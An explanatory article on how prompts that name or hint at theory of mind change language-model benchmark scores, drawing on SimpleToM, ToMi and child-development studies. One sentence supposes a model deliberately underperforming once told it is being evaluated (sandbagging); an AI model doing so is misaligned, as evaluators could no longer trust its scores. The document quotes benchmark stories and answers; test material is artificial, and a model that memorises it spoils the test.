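# Telling a language model which ability is being tested: what it does to the score and what it shows about hidden capability

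## What a test score shows, and what a model can be told about the test

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to measure what large language models can do. A benchmark score depends on the exact words of the prompt as well as on the model, and it can rise by tens of percentage points when the tester adds a line that names the ability under test or points toward it. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want and to use that to predict or judge what they do. Child psychologists found much the same effect in the 1960s, when some children who did badly on a memory test did better once an adult told them how to approach it. In both cases the tester has two scores for one subject and must decide what each shows.

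*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) includes a two-sentence story about a can of Pringles with moldy chips in it. Mary takes the can from a supermarket shelf and walks to the cashier. The model is then asked whether Mary will pay for the chips or report the mold. She will pay, because she can't see through the can and so doesn't know about the mold. A tester can ask the question on its own or put one line above it, "think about what each person is aware of". The line doesn't change the story, the two options or the correct answer. Yet a model may answer that Mary will report the mold without the added line and that she will pay with it.

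An ability instruction is text added to a test prompt that names the ability under test or tells the model to attend to what that ability requires. The baseline prompt is the same prompt without that text. Performance is what the model does under the prompt and scoring the tester used, so every benchmark score measures performance. Capability is what the model can do under suitable conditions, though philosophers disagree about which conditions are suitable. A capability is hidden if the model has it but doesn't show it under the baseline prompt.

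Spontaneous use means using an ability where a task needs it, without being told to. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full capability, through prompts, worked examples, tools or further training. A company that wants a shopping assistant should care about spontaneous use, since its customers won't remind the assistant to consider what other people know. Someone who wants to know how well a model could manipulate people when a skilled user prompts it should care about elicitation. The baseline score is more useful to the company, and the score with help is more useful for assessing manipulation.

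### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked whether chimpanzees have one, as Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) note in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The standard test is the false-belief task. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a box and leaves, and Anne moves it somewhere else while she is away. The person being tested is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Sally's belief about where the marble is no longer matches its actual location, so anyone who tracks only the marble will give the wrong answer. Children of 4 and 5 often get it right, but 3-year-olds mostly don't.

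In a matched true-belief item, Sally watches Anne move the marble, so the correct answer changes to the new place. Testers need both kinds of item because a respondent who always picks the place where the marble isn't would pass every false-belief item without understanding anything about Sally.

Sarıtaş and colleagues list false beliefs about an object's location, about the contents of a container, and about what an object is when its looks are misleading. The story of the moldy chips is about the contents of a container. Gu and colleagues collected 1,147 stories of this sort, covering ten everyday situations such as secondhand sales and locked phones, and they ask three questions about each. In the chips story, they ask whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mold, what she will do next, and, once the tester reveals that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Recent models answer the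 first question almost perfectly and do much worse on the other two, which makes the benchmark well suited to studying ability instructions.

Gu and colleagues also kept words like "see", "notice" and "believe" out of the stories. Older tests are full of these words, and they argue that such verbs cue a model to the importance of perception and belief. If they are right, a baseline prompt can already contain some of the help that an ability instruction is supposed to add, so comparing scores with and without the instruction will underestimate the effect of that help.

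### Four things a prompt can give

To answer the question about Mary's next action, a model has to recognize that the answer depends on what Mary knows, infer that she doesn't know about the mold because the can is closed, and work out what she will do as a result. A prompt can supply more or less of this reasoning.

| What the prompt gives | Example for the moldy chips | What the model still has to do |
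|---|---|---|
| The name of the ability | "This question tests theory of mind." | Connect the name to this story, infer what Mary knows, predict her action |
| A direction of attention | "Think about what each person is aware of." | Infer what Mary knows, predict her action |
| A procedure | "List what each person could see or hear. Write down what each one knows. Then answer." | Carry out each step correctly |
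| An intermediate result | "Is Mary aware of the mold? No." | Predict her action |

The name of the ability gives away the least, and "theory of mind" is a rather vague name. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides it into 31 abilities, including recognizing mixed emotions, white lies and social blunders. A model that reads "theory of mind" above the story about the chips still has to work out that knowledge is the relevant part. So if the name alone raises the score, the model worked out most of what the task required by itself. If the score doesn't change, the tester has learned little, since the model may be able to track what Mary knows but have failed to connect the name with the task.

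A prompt that directs the model's attention to the relevant feature of the story removes that difficulty, but the model still has to work out that Mary is unaware. A prompt that gives a procedure also fixes the order of the steps. This can help a model that would otherwise skip a step, but a model that can't infer what a person knows from what they could see will fail at the second step, however clearly the prompt describes it.

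An intermediate result differs from other help because it gives the model part of the solution. In theory-of-mind tests, it is usually a mental-state reminder, which is a question about what the character knows, along with its answer, placed before the scored question. A higher score after a reminder shows that the model can infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary doesn't know", but it isn't evidence that the model can work out for itself that Mary doesn't know. To test that, the tester needs a separate result, such as the model's answer when asked directly whether Mary is aware of the mold.

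Actual instructions often both name the ability being tested and tell the model what to consider. "This is a theory-of-mind question, so consider what Mary has seen" does both, so if the score rises, the tester can't tell from that alone which part helped.

All four differ from telling the model only that it is taking a test. The sentence "this is an evaluation" contains no information about Mary, about knowledge or about how to reach the answer. If it changes the score, the cause must be how the model responds to being told about a test. It might work more carefully, or it might deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. That effect is worth studying, but it is a separate subject. The two overlap in the prompt "this question tests theory of mind", which both names the ability and announces a test. To measure what the name contributes, a tester should therefore compare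 that prompt with one that says only "this question is a test".

### From the prompt to the score

An ability instruction can appear next to the question, as in the example above, or in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. An instruction in the system prompt applies to every item that follows, including items where it is irrelevant or misleading.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. Chen and colleagues ran ten models with two prompts, one asking directly for a choice and the other asking for step-by-step reasoning. A request for step-by-step reasoning leaves open what the reasoning should be about, so it is not an ability instruction. But an ability instruction may well lead a model to write more before it answers, and the extra reasoning, rather than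 the instruction's content, could then explain a gain in the score. Some models reason at length without being asked. Gu and colleagues remark that OpenAI's o1 models behave more like other models with a chain-of-thought prompt, so for models of that type the baseline already includes reasoning.

Most of the scores in this field come from multiple-choice questions. The model reads a story, a question and a set of options, exactly one of which is correct, and accuracy is the share of items on which it picks that one. A program can do the scoring, whereas open answers often need a human judge. Models can favor an option because of its letter or position, and Chen and colleagues guarded against this by shuffling the options five times and taking the answer that each model chose most often. (They skipped the shuffling for GPT-4, which had given very consistent answers in a pilot.)

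Guessing gives an average score of 25 percent with four options and 50 percent with two. A score far below that level suggests systematic errors. For example, a model that answers from the facts of the story, without taking into account that Mary doesn't know them, will keep choosing "report the mold" and score near zero on the two-option question. An instruction that merely broke this habit and left the model guessing would raise accuracy to about 50 percent without giving the model any understanding of Mary.

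### Children who could and didn't

In 1966, Flavell, Beach and Chinsky published a study of 60 children in kindergarten, second grade and fifth grade. An experimenter pointed to several pictures in order, and after 15 seconds the child had to point to them in the same order. During the wait, the child wore a toy space helmet with the visor down so that a lip-reading observer could freely watch the child's mouth. The youngest children almost never said the names of the pictures to themselves, while the older ones often did. Elliott, Morey and colleagues (2021), in *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)*, describe Flavell's favored explanation, a production deficiency, in which young children fail to produce a strategy that would help them remember. The rival explanation was a mediational deficiency, in which children produce the strategy but it doesn't help them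 remember.

Telling a child to use the strategy is a way to find out whether it would help. *Is Verbal Rehearsal Strategic?* (Morey, AuBuchon and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a 1967 experiment in which Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell did this with 6- and 7-year-olds. They first observed which children rehearsed without being told to. Then, over two trials, they instructed children to name each picture aloud repeatedly. Children who hadn't rehearsed before now did so consistently, and their recall improved. But when the experimenters let them choose, most of these children stopped rehearsing and lost the gain. In the terms used above, the children had received a procedure. They could carry it out, but most didn't keep using it without instruction, even though it had helped them.

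Elliott and colleagues later repeated the 1966 study in 17 laboratories and found that many 5- and 6-year-olds do name the pictures at least some of the time. Morey and colleagues reviewed video of 522 of those children and found that most, at every age from 5 to 10, never visibly rehearsed, but that recall was better on the trials where a child did. Whether a child rehearses spontaneously seems to vary from one trial to the next, so seeing a child rehearse once doesn't show that the child does so consistently.

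When an instruction raises a weak model's score, the lack of that instruction is not necessarily why the model scored below a stronger one, although people tend to infer this. *The development of memory maintenance strategies* (Miller, McCulloch and Jarrold, 2015) tested similar reasoning in 5- and 6-year-olds and children about two years older. It compared children trained to rehearse with children trained only to name the latest picture. Rehearsal training improved recall, and the benefit did not depend on age. If the younger children had been held back by a failure to rehearse, they should have gained more than the older ones. The study had only eight children of each age in each training group, so it could have missed a modest difference, but the same logic applies to models.

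The nearest precedent for today's prompts is a one-word change to a question put to 3-year-olds. In 1991, Michael Siegal and Karen Beattie suspected that children this age misunderstand the false-belief question. A child asked where Sally will look for her marble may think the question is where she should look to find it. Siegal and Beattie therefore asked where the character will look *first*. Yazdi, German and colleagues (2006), a group that included Siegal, report the 1991 results next to their own in *Competence and performance in belief-desire reasoning across two cultures*. Each child heard two stories, so a child who guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. With the standard question, 4 of 20 three-year-olds got both right, compared with 12 of 20 when the question included "first". Bloom and German (2000) count misunderstanding the question among the ordinary demands of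 the task, along with having to remember both where the object was and where it is now.

Siegal and Beattie tested whether "first" just nudges children toward the place where the object isn't by including true-belief stories, in which that answer is wrong. In groups of 12, the new wording raised the share of correct answers on false-belief stories from 42 to 83 percent. On true-belief stories the share fell from 92 to 83 percent, a difference of one child. A general pull toward the empty location would have lowered the true-belief scores much more.

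Yazdi and colleagues found the same advantage in Iran, where 4 of 45 three-year-olds answered correctly on both stories when asked the standard question, and 17 of 45 did when asked the new one. In a further experiment in Britain, they asked each child two questions. Among the youngest, 14 percent could say where Sally thinks her marble is, and 55 percent could say where she will look first.

Researchers disagree about what the gain means. Wellman, Cross and Watson, who pooled the published false-belief studies in 2001, held that children acquire the concept of a false belief at around 4, and that helpful wording works only for children who have nearly acquired it. Yazdi and colleagues reply that the wording helped children across the whole range from 3 to 4. They conclude that 3-year-olds already have the concept but have trouble setting aside what they know about the object's location,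 and that "first" makes the other location easier to consider. Rubio Fernandez and Geurts (2016) are more skeptical of the effect, because "look first" helped in some age groups and not in others, and because the 2001 analysis found no reliable influence of the question's form.

Siegal and Beattie argue that the new wording clarified a question children had been taking in another sense, rather than helping them with beliefs. This is a concern for anyone testing language models, because the third question about Mary is open to a similar misreading. "Was that reasonable?" can mean reasonable given what she knew or given the state of the chips. An instruction to think about what Mary is aware of directs the model's attention and also clarifies which meaning the tester intended.

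## Choosing how directly to name the ability

A tester who writes an ability instruction has to decide how much to reveal. Gu and colleagues tested the same models on the same SimpleToM stories, with instructions that ranged from a vague mention of mental states to most of the solution. The vague instruction barely changed accuracy, but adding one sentence about what each person is aware of raised it by around 20 points on some questions.

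### Making and checking the stories

Gu and colleagues first posted SimpleToM in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They wrote an example story by hand for each of the ten everyday situations. Language models then suggested new people and objects and wrote stories around them. The models also wrote two options for each behavior question, one describing what the character would do without knowing the hidden fact and the other what the character would do if they knew it. For each set of people and objects, the models wrote three stories that varied how bad the hidden fact was. For example, a bag of potato chips could contain moldy chips, a dead cockroach or several fried rats.

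This gave 3,600 stories, and three crowdworkers checked each one. They judged whether the hidden fact was unusual, whether the character would be unlikely to notice it, whether only someone unaware of the fact would take the first action, and whether only someone aware of it would take the second. Gu and colleagues removed a story if any worker answered "no" to any question, which left 1,147. Only 19 of 100 candidate workers had passed the qualifying round.

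The workers didn't check the judgment questions. Gu and colleagues assume that a person who takes the natural action without knowing the hidden fact has acted reasonably. They also collected human answers to all three questions about 50 of the stories, one answer per question, and people's accuracy dropped far less from question to question than the models' did. This small sample gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests most people share the intended reading of "reasonable".

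### Scores without any help

The table shows accuracy under the baseline prompt, in percent, for 8 of the 21 models that Gu and colleagues tested. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the margin of error on each score is 3 points or less.

| Model | Mental state: is she aware? | Behavior: what will she do? | Judgment: was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
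| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 almost always correctly identifies that the character doesn't know the hidden fact. It still predicts the wrong action in more than a third of the stories and judges the character's behavior unreasonable in 60 percent of them, compared with about 85 percent for GPT-4o. In one story, a sports therapist praises a recovery cream to an athlete without mentioning that it contains a banned substance. Models are comparatively good at predicting behavior in stories where a healthcare provider hides something, so they tend to predict that the athlete will buy the cream, but they then judge the purchase unreasonable even though the athlete doesn't know about the banned substance.

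Part of this could come from the two possible meanings of "reasonable" in the judgment question. Gu and colleagues tried several rewordings, such as asking whether the person was wrong to act that way, and GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 30 percent. They conclude that the wording isn't the cause. But none of the rewordings they print adds anything like "given what she knew", so both meanings remain possible in each one. The behavior question doesn't have this ambiguity, so its scores are easier to interpret.

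More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. When Gu and colleagues set OpenAI's o1 to high reasoning effort, its behavior score went from 58.8 to 60.2 percent and its judgment score from 32.5 to 33.3.

### From "mental state" to "aware"

Gu and colleagues ran the experiments with instructions on GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three strong 2024 models from different companies. They left out models with built-in reasoning, partly because some didn't allow changes to the system prompt.

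Their vaguest instruction is a system prompt telling the model to carefully consider every aspect of the input, including "the mental state of all the entities involved". With this prompt, behavior accuracy fell by 2.2 points for GPT-4o but rose by 1.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.3 for Llama-3.1-405B. Judgment accuracy barely changed.

System prompts that give no advice about the task can have effects of this size. In a separate experiment, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet short descriptions of a person to imitate. Telling GPT-4o that it was a factory worker who distrusts the COVID-19 vaccine raised its behavior accuracy by 6.3 points, as much as the mental-state instruction's largest gain with any model. Telling it that it was a clinical psychologist raised the score by 4.4 points. So a gain of a few points from a vague instruction is weak evidence that the model used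 the instruction's content.

Gu and colleagues then added "think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of" to the same system prompt, as an example of what to consider. With this addition, behavior accuracy was 19.1 points above the baseline for GPT-4o, 21.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 25.1 for Llama-3.1-405B.

The most likely reason is that "mental state" is too broad. Mary has hopes, moods and intentions as well as knowledge, and a model that considers all of them still has to identify her knowledge as what settles the question. The word "aware" specifies the one difference between the two options. However, the longer prompt also mentions the characters' minds twice, and Gu and colleagues didn't test an equally long addition without the word "aware". A general bias toward the unaware answer would also raise the score, because the character is unaware in every SimpleToM story.

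Here are the behavior scores for all the kinds of help, in percent. "Awareness hint" stands for the added sentence.

| Help with the behavior question | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 58.2 | 67.0 |
| System prompt: consider mental states | 47.3 | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| Same system prompt with the awareness hint | 68.6 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Chain of thought | 62.8 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
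| Chain of thought with the awareness hint | 87.4 | 87.5 | 92.7 |
| Mental-state reminder | 82.8 | 89.5 | 96.9 |
| Reminder and chain of thought with the awareness hint | 93.5 | 94.9 | 96.9 |

The judgment scores follow a different pattern:

| Help with the judgment question | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 10.0 | 24.9 |
| System prompt: consider mental states | 14.9 | 9.9 | 27.1 |
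| Same system prompt with the awareness hint | 20.5 | 15.4 | 52.2 |
| Chain of thought | 39.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Chain of thought with the awareness hint | 86.7 | 79.9 | 77.8 |
| Mental-state reminder | 42.2 | 25.8 | 84.1 |
| Reminder and chain of thought with the awareness hint | 94.7 | 90.7 | 96.5 |

### Reasoning with and without the hint

The generic chain-of-thought prompt raised behavior scores for two of the three models and barely changed Llama-3.1-405B's. It raised judgment scores for all three, but none reached 40 percent.

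With the awareness hint added, the same prompt produced some of the largest gains in the study. The two chain-of-thought prompts differ only in the hint, so comparing them shows what it contributes once the model is already reasoning. The hint raised behavior scores by 24.6 points for GPT-4o, 30.3 for Llama-3.1-405B and 15.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it raised judgment scores by 38 to 48 points.

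On judgment, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B needed the hint and the reasoning together. The system prompt with the hint raised GPT-4o's score by 5.2 points and generic reasoning raised it by 23.9, but reasoning with the hint raised it by 71.4. Llama-3.1-405B gained 5.4, 25.2 and 69.9 points from the same three prompts. A tester who had tried the hint only on models that answer immediately would have concluded that it was nearly useless for judgment. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the hint was in the system prompt in one case and after the question in the other.)

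One of the stories that Gu and colleagues print shows what the hint changes. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox toward the community garden. The model has to say whether the neighbor will offer to help carry it or will keep a safe distance and alert animal control. The neighbor can't see into the toolbox, so the correct answer is the offer of help. (The story contains "sees", one of the words that Gu and colleagues meant to keep out.)

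GPT-4o chose animal control both when it answered immediately and when it reasoned step by step. Its reasoning correctly begins by noting that the snake is in the toolbox and that the neighbor sees Emily carrying the toolbox. It then wrongly infers that because the toolbox contains a dangerous snake, "the neighbor's primary concern would likely be safety". It describes what the neighbor would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that the snake is there, although nothing in the story would make the neighbor suspect it. The rest of the reasoning would be sensible if the neighbor knew about the snake.

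When the prompt included the awareness hint, GPT-4o listed the neighbor's not knowing about the snake among the facts, then checked each option against it. It wrote that alerting animal control would make sense if the neighbor knew, and that an offer of help makes sense for someone who sees only a heavy toolbox. GPT-4o also answers correctly when asked directly whether the neighbor is aware of the snake. So it could make the inference in this story, but generic reasoning didn't lead it to do so when the answer depended on it.

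### Giving the model its own answer

Gu and colleagues' mental-state reminders repeat the answer the model gave when asked the awareness question separately, even if that answer was wrong. GPT-3.5 got the awareness question wrong in nearly two-thirds of the stories, so most of its reminders were false, and its behavior score rose only from 7.6 to 12.2 percent. For the three stronger models, at least 95 percent of the reminders were correct.

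The reminder raised their behavior scores by about 30 points or slightly more. Gu and colleagues point out that it both supplies the fact that the character is unaware and alerts the model that awareness might matter. The awareness hint in the system prompt does only the second, and it produced 57 percent of the reminder's gain for GPT-4o, 73 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80 percent for Llama-3.1-405B. Much of the reminder's benefit on behavior questions may therefore come from alerting the model that awareness might matter, with the fact itself adding less.

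On judgment, the reminder revealed more than the awareness hint but often helped less. When the prompt stated directly above the question that Mary is unaware, GPT-4o scored 42.2 percent and Llama-3.1-405B scored 25.8 percent, both below chance. When they instead got the hint and room to reason, they scored 86.7 and 79.9 percent. These two models evidently had trouble getting from "she doesn't know" to "so she acted reasonably", and writing out the steps helped them more than being given the first one. A tester who used only the reminder, assuming that the most revealing prompt gives the highest score, would have badly underestimated GPT-4o.

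Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with 84.1 percent after the reminder and 77.8 percent when it reasoned with the hint. One of its failures concerns William, who has an infected spider bite on his stomach. A coworker who has no way of knowing this invites him to a beach volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. When Claude reasoned with the hint, it wrote that it was unclear whether the coworker knew about the bite, and called the behavior unreasonable either way. With its own earlier answer in the prompt, it assumed the coworker didn't know and called the behavior reasonable. Claude's objection has some merit, because expecting enthusiasm from anyone is a little presumptuous. Some of the remaining errors on judgment may come from awkward items like this one.

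Combining the reminder with reasoning and the awareness hint gave the best overall results. Average accuracy across all three question types reached 94.4 percent for Llama-3.1-405B, 94.6 for GPT-4o and 97.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gu and colleagues take these high scores as a sign that the stories and their answers are sound, since models couldn't score so well on a benchmark full of errors. They also think the need for so much specific guidance suggests fragility.

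With the reminder, one model, Llama-3.1-8B, did slightly worse overall, and its average over all three questions fell by 2 points. That small drop conceals two large changes, because its behavior score rose from 38.5 to 59.8 percent while its judgment score fell from 54.6 to 27.2 percent.

False reminders can explain at most 12 points of the 27-point drop, because Llama-3.1-8B answers the awareness question wrongly in only 12 percent of stories. More likely, the model was already guessing before the reminder was added. Its score of 54.6 percent was close to chance, and Gu and colleagues found that in a third of the stories it predicted the wrong action but still judged correctly, which is hard to explain if it had worked out what the character knew. The reminder quotes the hidden fact a second time, just above the scored question. That may have pushed the model toward the mistake that larger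 models make, condemning Mary because the chips are moldy.

The starting score also seems to depend on how the tester runs the model. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored only 26.2 percent on judgment with no help. If the model had started there, the reminder would not have had a near-chance score to worsen.

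### Which wording to use

The awareness hint has a practical advantage over the reminder. The same wording can be used for all 1,147 stories and doesn't contain the answer to any of them, whereas the tester has to ask the model another question to produce a reminder for each story. The hint also takes little computation if it goes in the system prompt. Reasoning takes more, because the models wrote an average of 230 to 298 tokens (words or pieces of words) per behavior question when they reasoned with the hint, compared with about two when they only gave a letter.

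But Gu and colleagues could write such an effective hint because they had built the benchmark and knew that every story depends on what someone is aware of. Ordinary users usually won't recognize that their question depends on this, so the score with the hint is a poor guide to how well the model uses the ability without being told to.

For this reason, at least one vague and one specific instruction are worth running, each with and without chain of thought and with otherwise identical wording. If only the specific instruction works, as happened here, the model probably has trouble noticing which feature of the situation matters. If the specific one also fails, the tester should look at later steps, as with GPT-4o's judgments after the reminder. None of the study's prompts contains the words "theory of mind", so it didn't test the vaguest kind of help, which is to give only the ability's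 name. The system prompt about mental states comes closest, and its weak results suggest that the name alone would help these models little, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

### Do newer models still need the hint?

All of these results with instructions were for models released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models don't always have higher baseline scores. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored slightly lower on behavior than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did a year before, but higher on judgment. With the one-sentence awareness hint in its system prompt and no chain of thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.9 percent on behavior and 52.2 percent on judgment, above GPT-5's baseline on both. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview scored 84.1 percent on behavior, but the full o1 that followed it scored only 58.8 percent.

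Models do better on more traditional tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude, the last with its reasoning switched on and off, on stories from psychology. Models got full marks only when both the answer and the explanation were right. On the Sally-Anne task and a harder version about what one character believes another believes, every model got full marks except Grok-3-mini, which lost some on the harder version. The models also made very few mistakes on stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing.

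De Haan and colleagues noticed that reasoning models sometimes list what each character believes before they answer, although nothing in the prompt asks for it. The awareness hint requests something similar, so the models seem to need it less for these stories. But the wording of the questions helps prompt these lists. Claude wrote one after being asked whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him, which makes it obvious that beliefs matter. SimpleToM's behavior question mentions only what Mary will do next. A model could therefore do well on the traditional tests and still need a hint for SimpleToM, and GPT-5's scores on the two fit this pattern.

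De Haan and colleagues also wrote 14 new items, each making a small change to a classic test. On ten of them, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70 percent without it. In the other four, the character can see where the object is, because the container is transparent or the object lies on top of something. Claude got no marks on these in either mode, and the other models did almost as badly.

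In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think that models fail here because they can't picture the scene. Claude's remark suggests that it may instead have recognized the type of test and given the usual answer. Either way, it identified the ability being tested without being told, but didn't check what Adu could see.

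More reasoning can also shift errors from one kind of item to another. De Haan and colleagues reprint 2025 results from Kim and colleagues on a reworded version of an older benchmark, which has both false-belief and true-belief items. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 62.5 to 99.5 percent on false-belief items but fell from 65.5 to 28.5 percent on true-belief items. SimpleToM has no true-belief stories, so a model that changed this way would look better on it.

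Models from 2026 do much better than earlier ones on demanding tests of belief, but they remain behind people. According to a LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on a strict measure of belief tracking, compared with 87.5 for people and an earlier score of 12.3 for GPT-4. The newer models' performance still depends on how the question is asked. They do better when choosing between two accounts of what one person believes than when listing everyone who has a piece of information.

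In the newest experiment with hints on SimpleToM, from October 2026, Saxena and colleagues tried mental-state reminders on three fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B. They describe the behavior of frontier models as an open question. Nobody appears to have published a test of the awareness hint on GPT-5 or on any frontier model from 2026, although repeating the experiment would take only the public stories and one added sentence.

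## Giving the model a procedure for tracking what characters know

The awareness hint in SimpleToM told models what to think about but not how. Other researchers also prescribe the steps. A model left to reason freely can go wrong from the start, as GPT-4o did in the story of the snake in the toolbox. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) notes that on several theory-of-mind benchmarks, chain of thought helped little or even made errors worse when the model began from the wrong perspective.

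A short story from ToMi, a benchmark of stories written from templates, can show how the procedures differ. Liam, Jackson and Owen enter the front yard. The radish is in the crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to the bottle. Where will Liam look for the radish, in the crate or in the bottle? He didn't see the move, so he will look in the crate.

### Removing what Liam doesn't know

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimToM, a method based on simulation theory. The theory holds that people understand others by first imagining themselves in the other person's position and then reasoning from there. SimToM gives each step its own prompt.

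The first prompt contains the story and asks the model to output only the events that Liam knows about. It also gives three rules: characters know about everything they do, they know about everything that happens in the room they are in, and they don't know what happens in a room after they leave it. A correct output includes the radish in the crate and Liam's exit but not Owen's move. The second prompt contains this filtered story, the words "You are Liam" and the question. It omits the original story, so the bottle appears only as an answer option.

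Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on 1,000 questions from ToMi and 800 from BigToM, whose stories read more naturally. Each question has two options. The table shows accuracy on ToMi in percent. The rows marked "with the rules" show results for an ordinary prompt with SimToM's three rules added, a variant they tried only with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo, false belief | GPT-3.5-Turbo, true belief | GPT-4, false belief | GPT-4, true belief |
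|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 67.3 | 54.3 | 25.5 | 90.8 |
| Question only, with the rules | 71.5 | 48.3 | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 34.0 | 77.5 | 74.3 | 61.8 |
| Chain of thought, with the rules | 78.8 | 48.0 | – | – |
| SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 |

GPT-4's score rose 62 points on false-belief questions and fell 9 points on true-belief ones. Without help, it had answered only 2 percent of the simplest false-belief questions correctly, so it was almost always giving the object's real location.

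On BigToM's false-belief questions, SimToM raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 41.0 to 70.5 percent and GPT-4's from 89.0 to 92.0. Llama2-7B's rose from 47.5 to 70.5 percent, but its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 59.8 to 44.0, which offset about two-thirds of the gain.

Under chain of thought, the rules raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's false-belief accuracy by 45 points and lowered its true-belief accuracy by almost 30, which left SimToM ahead by only 2 and 3 points on the two kinds of question. Most of SimToM's remaining lead in overall accuracy comes from questions about where the object is or was, which don't depend on anyone's beliefs. So in this experiment, the rules alone could account for most of the difference between SimToM and chain of thought on false-belief questions. Wilf and colleagues conclude from the same results that the rules don't inflate SimToM's advantage, and the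 rules did hardly change GPT-3.5-Turbo's overall accuracy.

Wilf and colleagues also combined the two steps in a single prompt, so the model could still see the original story when it answered. GPT-3.5-Turbo's false-belief accuracy was then 58.8 percent on ToMi and 50.8 percent on BigToM. They observed that it often answered according to what was really true, and they conclude that filtering needs its own prompt. However, its true-belief accuracy on BigToM was also only 58.8 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for the two-prompt version. A model that only reported what was really true would have done well on those questions, so the long combined prompt may have caused other kinds of error.

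SimToM's results with other models vary. *UniToMBench* (2025) reports that it helped OpenAI's models most consistently and lowered some scores for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B. In *Decompose-ToM* (2025), SimToM was only slightly better than an ordinary prompt for Llama-3-70B on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of beliefs about other people's beliefs. Saxena and colleagues include SimToM in their October 2026 comparison of ways to help small models.

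### How the filter loses information

The second prompt doesn't contain the original story, so the model can't correct a mistake from the first step. GPT-3.5-Turbo made such a mistake when it filtered the story for Liam. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) prints the filtered version, which says only that Liam entered the front yard and left. The model had correctly removed Owen's move, but it had also removed the sentence about the crate. With no information left about where the radish was, it chose the bottle.

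The model can also make the opposite mistake. In a BigToM story, a baker called Amaury takes a jar of raisins from the pantry, and his assistant accidentally swaps it for a jar of sultanas. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the swap and deleted only the last sentence, which established that Amaury hadn't noticed. It then answered that Amaury believes the jar contains sultanas, which is a reasonable reading of the shortened story.

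Jeon and Lee checked 50 false-belief questions from ToMi by hand. GPT-3.5-Turbo had removed something the character knew in 30 percent of them and kept something the character didn't know in 18 percent. Jeon and Lee blame the strict output format, since other research has found that models reason less well when they must answer in a fixed format.

Hiding events from a model can lower its accuracy even after it has reasoned freely about who knows what. When Jeon and Lee added a filtering step at that point, GPT-3.5-Turbo's false-belief accuracy fell by less than 2 points on ToMi and by about 5 on BigToM, but from 58.1 to 34.6 percent on FANToM. FANToM consists of conversations that someone leaves and later rejoins. In one, Elena describes her biggest challenge as a parent while Richard is away collecting a delivery. The model has to decide whether Richard believes this was her challenge or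 is unaware of what it was. A transcript without Elena's remark contains little sign of what Richard missed, which makes "unaware" harder to recognize as the right answer. This is probably part of the reason for the large drop, although Jeon and Lee attribute it more generally to errors in the extra step.

Filtering also assumes that a character knows only part of what the story contains, and nothing beyond it. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about real-world texts, where the model often had to fill in what the text left out. GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly suggested that someone who hadn't answered a message might be busy with schoolwork. In other cases it made things up, once basing a detailed perspective on a premise it had invented.

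### Stating what Liam doesn't know

PICTURE, from August 2026, gives the model the whole story. Its prompt for ToMi contains the same three rules as SimToM's, the question "What events does and does not Liam know about?" and an instruction to answer the main question by thinking step by step. GPT-3.5-Turbo went through the six events in order, wrote that Liam didn't know about Owen's move, and chose the crate. The model then extracts a short answer from this reasoning in response to a second prompt.

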